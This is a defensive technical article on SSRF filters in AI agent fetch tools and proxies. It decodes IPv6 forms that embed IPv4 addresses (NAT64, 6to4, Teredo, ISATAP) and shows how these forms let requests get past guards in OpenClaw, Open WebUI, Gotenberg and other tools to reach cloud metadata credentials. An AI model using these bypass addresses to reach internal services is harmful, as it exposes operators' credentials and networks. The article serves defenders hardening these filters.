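Refusing the whole link-local range is better than refusing only 169.254.169.254, because the range also includes the address that serves container credentials. Alibaba's metadata address is in the carrier-grade NAT range, so blocking it requires the rule for that range. Gotenberg, a service that converts web pages and office documents to PDF, added the carrier-grade NAT range to its checks in version 8.37.0, and its *Outbound URL Filtering* mentions metadata in that range when explaining why.

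Virtual machines on Azure use 168.63.129.16 to contact the platform, for example to fetch configuration for each machine's Azure agent. The address isn't in any special range, so a filter blocks it only if somebody has listed it individually. Open WebUI's list didn't include it until version 0.11.1, according to SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-87999*. Operators can add entries to that list but can't remove the built-in ones, which is sensible for addresses that no web page should lead to.

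A web-fetching tool can refuse 168.63.129.16 completely, but a firewall on an Azure machine usually has to allow port 53 to that address because it is Azure's default DNS resolver. The same problem arises on Google Cloud, where 169.254.169.254 answers both DNS and metadata requests.

Some filters also block the hostnames of metadata services, such as metadata.google.internal. This is harmless but adds little protection, since anyone who owns a domain can point it at the same address.

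### IPv4 addresses inside IPv6 addresses

An IPv6 address has 128 bits, which leaves plenty of room for a 32-bit IPv4 address. Several schemes for running the two protocols side by side make use of this. The address that got past Open WebUI's filter was 64:ff9b::a9fe:a9fe, which can be decoded by hand:

1. IPv6 addresses have eight groups of four hexadecimal digits, and a double colon stands for a run of zero groups. Written in full, the address is 0064:ff9b:0000:0000:0000:0000:a9fe:a9fe.
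2. The first six groups are the standard prefix for NAT64, a system that lets machines with only IPv6 contact IPv4 servers. The last two groups hold the IPv4 address.
3. Those two groups contain four bytes: a9, fe, a9 and fe.
4. In decimal, a9 is 10 × 16 + 9 = 169, and fe is 15 × 16 + 14 = 254.
5. The IPv4 address is therefore 169.254.169.254, the metadata service.

The table shows four ways to embed the internal service's address, 10.0.0.5, which is 0a00:0005 in hexadecimal.

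| Form | 10.0.0.5 in this form | Position of the IPv4 address | What a connection to an IPv4 service needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPv4-mapped | ::ffff:a00:5 | Last 32 bits | Nothing beyond an ordinary operating system |
| NAT64 | 64:ff9b::a00:5 | Last 32 bits | A gateway that translates internal addresses |
| 6to4 | 2002:a00:5:: | The 32 bits after 2002 | A tunnel, and a machine at the far end that unpacks it |
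| Teredo | 2001::f5ff:fffa | Last 32 bits, with every bit flipped | A tunnel, and a machine at the far end that unpacks it |

Mapped addresses are the most dangerous because they usually work without special equipment. When a program connects to ::ffff:a00:5, the operating system opens an IPv4 connection to 10.0.0.5.

A NAT64 address works only if the network has a gateway that removes the prefix and forwards the traffic over IPv4. RFC 6052, the IETF standard for 64:ff9b::/96, requires gateways to drop packets whose embedded address isn't public. A gateway that follows this rule would stop the attack on Open WebUI, but one that ignores it would send the request to 169.254.169.254 on its own network link. Any credentials returned would then belong to the gateway's machine, which might not be the one running Open WebUI.

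OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3645* explains that the researcher who reported the flaw ran Open WebUI's real code but imitated the gateway by assigning the translated addresses to the local machine. The test proves that the filter was wrong, but not that a typical cloud network would deliver the request. The risk is more serious with a second prefix, 64:ff9b:1::/48, which the IETF set aside for local use without the ban on private addresses. A company may well have set up a gateway to translate addresses with this prefix to private ones such as 10.0.0.5.

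6to4 and Teredo are less of a threat than advisories tend to suggest. Both wrap an IPv6 packet inside an IPv4 one, and the receiving machine has to unwrap it, which a metadata service or an ordinary internal web server doesn't do. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-45014* (2026), a database copy of an advisory about Gotenberg, claims that hosts with both protocols send traffic for these addresses straight to the embedded IPv4 destination. That claim is too broad to apply to every form it lists, and the demonstration checked only that Gotenberg's test classified three such addresses as public. Still, hardly any public service uses 6to4 or Teredo now, so refusing them disrupts almost nothing.

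A firewall rule on the proxy's machine may not make up for the omission. A rule against 10.0.0.0/8 blocks packets sent to a mapped address in that range, because they leave the machine as IPv4. The rule never matches NAT64 packets, which leave as IPv6 and become IPv4 only at the gateway. The operator also needs an IPv6 rule, or an IPv4 rule on the gateway.

### OpenClaw's series of repairs

OpenClaw, the agent that NVIDIA's NemoClaw runs in a sandbox, had a web-fetch guard that missed NAT64 addresses. Before OpenClaw's *fix(security): block SSRF IPv6 transition bypasses*, the guard looked for an embedded IPv4 address only in mapped addresses and in an obsolete form that puts zeros before the IPv4 address, so it treated 64:ff9b::a9fe:a9fe as an ordinary public IPv6 address.

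The new function recognises 6to4, Teredo and both NAT64 prefixes. It extracts the embedded IPv4 address and applies the existing IPv4 test, so a NAT64 address containing 169.254.169.254 fails and one containing 8.8.8.8, Google's public DNS server, passes. The developers also changed the code to treat any IPv6 address it can't parse as private, so the guard now refuses these addresses, which previously counted as public.

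As first committed, OpenClaw's code misses some NAT64 addresses. RFC 6052 permits several layouts for these addresses, depending on the length of the gateway's prefix. With a 48-bit prefix, the IPv4 address begins immediately after the prefix and has a zero byte in the middle. The code decodes addresses in the local-use range, 64:ff9b:1::/48, only when the IPv4 address is in the last 32 bits, which a code comment calls the common form. Refusing the whole range is safer unless the operator knows how the local gateway uses it. A gateway may also have a prefix from the company's own addresses, which the operator has to add because no general list can contain it.

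The NAT64 fix was one of at least six repairs to the same guard in early 2026. Before it, the guard had missed mapped addresses written out in full, such as 0:0:0:0:0:ffff:7f00:1 for 127.0.0.1, according to OSV's *GHSA-jrvc-8ff5-2f9f* (2026). A later repair dealt with ISATAP, another tunnelling scheme. An ISATAP address has the marker 5efe just before the IPv4 address but can begin with any prefix, so a list of ranges can't catch it. Version 2026.2.19 added a check for the marker, according to OSV's *GHSA-8cp7-rp8r-mg77* (2026).

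Version 2026.2.22 fixed the guard's omission of IPv4 ranges including 198.18.0.0/15, according to OSV's *GHSA-4rqq-w8v4-7p47* (2026). In March, OSV's *GHSA-h97f-6pqj-q452* (2026) reported that IPv6 multicast addresses passed the guard, and OSV's *GHSA-g86v-f9qv-rh6m* (2026) reported the same for four more special IPv6 ranges.

PraisonAI's developers had also fixed one bypass at a time, but they had a separate check in each tool. OpenClaw's developers used some of their own repairs to move checks into shared code, so that adding a range once would protect several parts of the program, but the list of ranges was still a problem.

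### Gotenberg's wider checks, and lists that go stale

Gotenberg had a similar flaw. According to the advisory that Positive Technologies reproduces, its test for public addresses used Go's standard functions, which unwrap IPv4-mapped IPv6 addresses but not IPv6 addresses that embed an IPv4 address in other ways. An attacker could publish a single AAAA record containing one of these other addresses and ask Gotenberg to convert a page at that hostname. If the network delivered the request, Gotenberg would return the reply as a PDF. Gotenberg pins the address it tested, but this didn't help because the test had already approved the attacker's address.

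Several other projects had the same omission. GCVE's *CVE-2026-44430* (2026) reports it in the MCP Registry, a directory of MCP servers, and Positive Technologies' page describes Gotenberg's flaw as a variant of that one. ToolHive, which runs MCP servers in containers, had its own test for private addresses that left out both NAT64 prefixes, according to GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Stacklok/Toolhive package*. Bifrost left out NAT64, 6to4 and carrier-grade NAT.

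Gotenberg now unwraps mapped, 6to4, Teredo and the rarer IPv4-translated addresses, and refuses them if the embedded address isn't public. Version 8.37.0 added carrier-grade NAT and the benchmarking range to the ranges it refuses. Gotenberg's documentation doesn't list NAT64 among the forms it unwraps, although the advisory named it, so an operator whose network uses NAT64 should test whether Gotenberg unwraps those addresses too.

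The wider checks are also off by default. Gotenberg 8.31.0 blocked private addresses by default when a page loaded images and other parts, but 8.32.0 allowed them again, on the grounds that Gotenberg normally runs in a trusted network behind the operator's own gateway. The operator has to turn on four separate settings, for web pages, webhooks, downloads and office documents.

The advisory's suggested fix instead refused every address in the NAT64 and 6to4 ranges, whatever IPv4 address it contained. This is simpler and avoids decoding errors. But on an IPv6-only network, the DNS resolver creates a 64:ff9b:: address for every site that has only IPv4, so the proxy would refuse all those sites. Decoding the standard NAT64 prefix and refusing the other forms is a reasonable compromise.

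Even a complete list goes out of date as the IETF assigns new ranges. safeurl is a Go library written specifically to prevent SSRF, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-54452* (2026) lists four IPv6 ranges it had missed:

- 64:ff9b:1::/48, the local-use NAT64 prefix
- 5f00::/16, for a routing system that large networks use internally
- 3fff::/20, for documentation
- 100:0:0:1::/64, a dummy prefix

A program can avoid most of this by listing the addresses it accepts and refusing the rest. IANA assigns public IPv6 addresses for ordinary use only from 2000::/3, which contains every address whose first group is between 2000 and 3fff. A program that accepts only this range will also refuse any new special range outside it, without an update. If safeurl had done this, it would have missed only the documentation range, where no real service should exist. The program still has to refuse a few ranges inside 2000::/3,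 including 6to4 and Teredo, and check for ISATAP's marker. It also needs the NAT64 exception on networks that depend on NAT64.

A proxy that doesn't need IPv6 can avoid IPv4 addresses embedded in IPv6 addresses by asking DNS only for A records and refusing literal IPv6 addresses.

### When internal doesn't mean private

All of these tests rely on internal services having private addresses and public services having public ones. This is usually the case, but an internal service can have a public address, and the reverse can also happen.

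Some organisations own large blocks of public addresses and use them for internal machines behind a firewall. Suppose a company's payroll server is at 198.51.100.40. Outsiders can't connect to it, but the agent's proxy can because it is inside the firewall. If files.partner.example resolves to that public address, it passes the range test. The operator therefore needs to add the company's public blocks and the proxy's own public address to the refused list. GitLab's *Filtering outbound requests* describes a similar rule for webhooks, which refuses the GitLab server's own address as well as the private ranges.

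Services outside the company that trust the company's address are harder to protect. For example, a hosted database might accept connections only from the public address of the company's proxy. To the database, a misdirected request from the agent looks like one from an authorised program. Refusing internal addresses wouldn't block this request because the database's address isn't internal, so the best protection is for the database to require a password or certificate as well.

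With split-horizon DNS, a hostname can resolve to different addresses inside and outside a network. A company might publish 203.0.113.10 for its document server to the outside world but give its own staff 10.0.0.5, so that their traffic stays on the internal network. An operator who looks up the name from home sees a public address and adds the name to the allowlist. The proxy uses the company's resolver and gets 10.0.0.5. If it refuses private addresses, the request fails for no obvious reason. If it allows them, the request works, but the proxy can also connect to 10.0.0.5 when an attacker's hostname resolves to that address.

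Giving the proxy an outside resolver fixes this only if the agent can use the public version of the service. Many internal services have no public version. Agents often need a private package mirror, a Git server or a language model running on the company's own hardware, and they couldn't reach these if the proxy refused every private address.

### How four products handle exceptions

The products below make this compromise in different ways. The table shows what happens when a hostname that the operator's policy permits resolves to each address.

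| Product | 127.0.0.1 | 10.0.0.5 | 169.254.169.254 | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nono 0.56.0 | Permits | Permits | Always refuses | None for link-local addresses |
| Codex | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | An exact local address or localhost, or a setting that opens local and private ranges generally |
| Docker sandboxes | Refuses, unless the hostname is listed | Refuses, unless the hostname is listed | Refuses, unless the hostname is listed | A listed hostname skips the range check |
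| GitLab webhooks | Refuses | Refuses | Not in the documented list | A hostname, address or range |

The developers of nono allow private addresses "for enterprise use", according to a comment in their tests, but block metadata services with no override. The strict block is sound, since an agent rarely has a good reason to read the proxy's cloud credentials. However, the filter treats only the link-local range and three listed names as metadata services. A hostname that resolves to Alibaba's 100.100.100.200, Azure's 168.63.129.16 or AWS's fd00:ec2::254 would pass. So would one that resolves to a NAT64 address containing 169.254.169.254, because the filter unwraps only IPv4-mapped addresses. The filter also allows loopback addresses, and therefore connections to services that listen only on the proxy's own machine.

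Codex, by contrast, blocks local and private addresses by default. To make an exception, an operator has to list an exact local address or localhost, and a wildcard rule doesn't count. According to OpenAI, a hostname that resolves to a private address stays blocked even if it is on the allowlist.

This stops an attacker from using a DNS record to reach a private address through a hostname the operator allowed. It also makes legitimate private servers harder to reach, such as a company's Git server at 10.0.0.5. The operator can apparently allow the literal address, but the agent's tools must then connect by IP address, and the server's certificate probably covers only its hostname. The operator could instead turn on allow_local_binding, but that opens private addresses in general.

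Docker's sandboxes block private, loopback and link-local addresses by default. Docker's *Network policies* explains that hosts the operator has explicitly allowed skip this check, "for performance". Testing an address against eight ranges takes a tiny fraction of the time needed to open a connection, so skipping the check saves too little time to justify the risk. For operators who want strict control, Docker recommends a mode that denies everything except listed hosts. Every host the agent can reach in that mode is listed, so the address check never runs. If the DNS answer for an allowed name changes to 10.0.0.5, the stricter policy lets the connection through, whereas the default policy would block a connection to that address for an unlisted hostname.

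GitLab lets administrators list exceptions by hostname, address or range. An entry for a hostname or a single address can include a port, so 127.0.0.1:8080 permits only port 8080 on that address. Wildcards aren't allowed, so a single entry can't exempt every subdomain. Webhooks that project maintainers create can't reach the local network by default, but "system hooks", which belong to the whole installation, can.

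GitLab's documentation gives the range for IPv6 site-local addresses, a retired kind of private address, as ffc0::/10. The correct range is fec0::/10, and ffc0::/10 is part of multicast. The error may be only in the documentation, but an operator who copies ranges from there into a firewall would copy it too. IANA's registries are a better source.

Gotenberg's exceptions are patterns that match the URL, and a match turns off the address check. A pattern for trusted.example.com that ends at the hostname also matches trusted.example.com.attacker.example. The owner of attacker.example can point that name to 10.0.0.5. Since version 8.37.0, Gotenberg has logged a warning at startup about patterns with this kind of mistake, but it starts anyway.

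### Tying each name to its addresses

An exception usually turns off a test, but it can instead replace the test with a narrower one by listing the addresses that a particular hostname should have. The next table compares a blocklist of ranges with an allowlist that stores the expected addresses for every hostname.

| Situation | Blocklist of ranges | Expected addresses for each name |
|---|---|---|
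| files.partner.example changes to 10.0.0.5 | Refuses | Refuses |
| The company's Git server is at 10.0.0.5 | Refuses a service the agent needs | Permits |
| files.partner.example changes to the payroll server's public address | Permits, unless the operator listed the address | Refuses |
| An expired alias leads to a stranger's public server | Permits | Refuses, unless the stranger's server is in an expected range |
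| The partner moves to a new hosting company | Permits | Refuses until the operator updates the list |

Expected addresses give better protection in nearly every case. They are practical for internal services, such as a company's own Git server, because the company controls the server and knows when its address will change.

Lists of allowed addresses are often impractical for public services, because content networks rotate their addresses and a partner may change hosting companies without notice. Some companies publish their address ranges, but a big cloud's ranges include machines that anyone can rent. An attacker who rents one would pass a test for "an AWS address", so the operator would be maintaining the list for very little protection.

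The sensible arrangement for most proxies is therefore a mixture. A public service gets any public address, and an internal service gets the exact addresses and ports the operator has listed for it:

```
permitted(host, port, address):
    a = parse(address)
    if a cannot be parsed:              refuse
    if a contains an IPv4 address:      a = that IPv4 address

# or refuse the form outright
    if a belongs to a metadata service: refuse

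    if host has listed addresses:
        permit only if (a, port) is on that list

    permit only if a is public and not one of the company's own
```

The proxy checks for metadata addresses before it consults the operator's list, so a careless exception can't override the check. The check has to cover Azure's and Alibaba's addresses as well as the link-local range. It leaves out loopback addresses because an operator may want to let the agent use a model server on the same machine. The operator might then list an exception for models.corp.example at 127.0.0.1, port 11434. The exception applies only to that hostname, so the proxy still refuses files.partner.example if it later resolves to 127.0.0.1.

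A pinned client can run this function just before connecting, and a Go program can run it in ControlContext. A firewall can repeat only the parts that don't need the hostname. These include the metadata rule, which is probably the most valuable one to repeat there.

For a few important public services with stable addresses, such as a bank's payment interface, the operator can also record the expected addresses. It makes sense to log mismatches for some weeks before refusing them, to learn how often the addresses change. A sudden change to an unfamiliar network is worth a phone call to the partner in any case.
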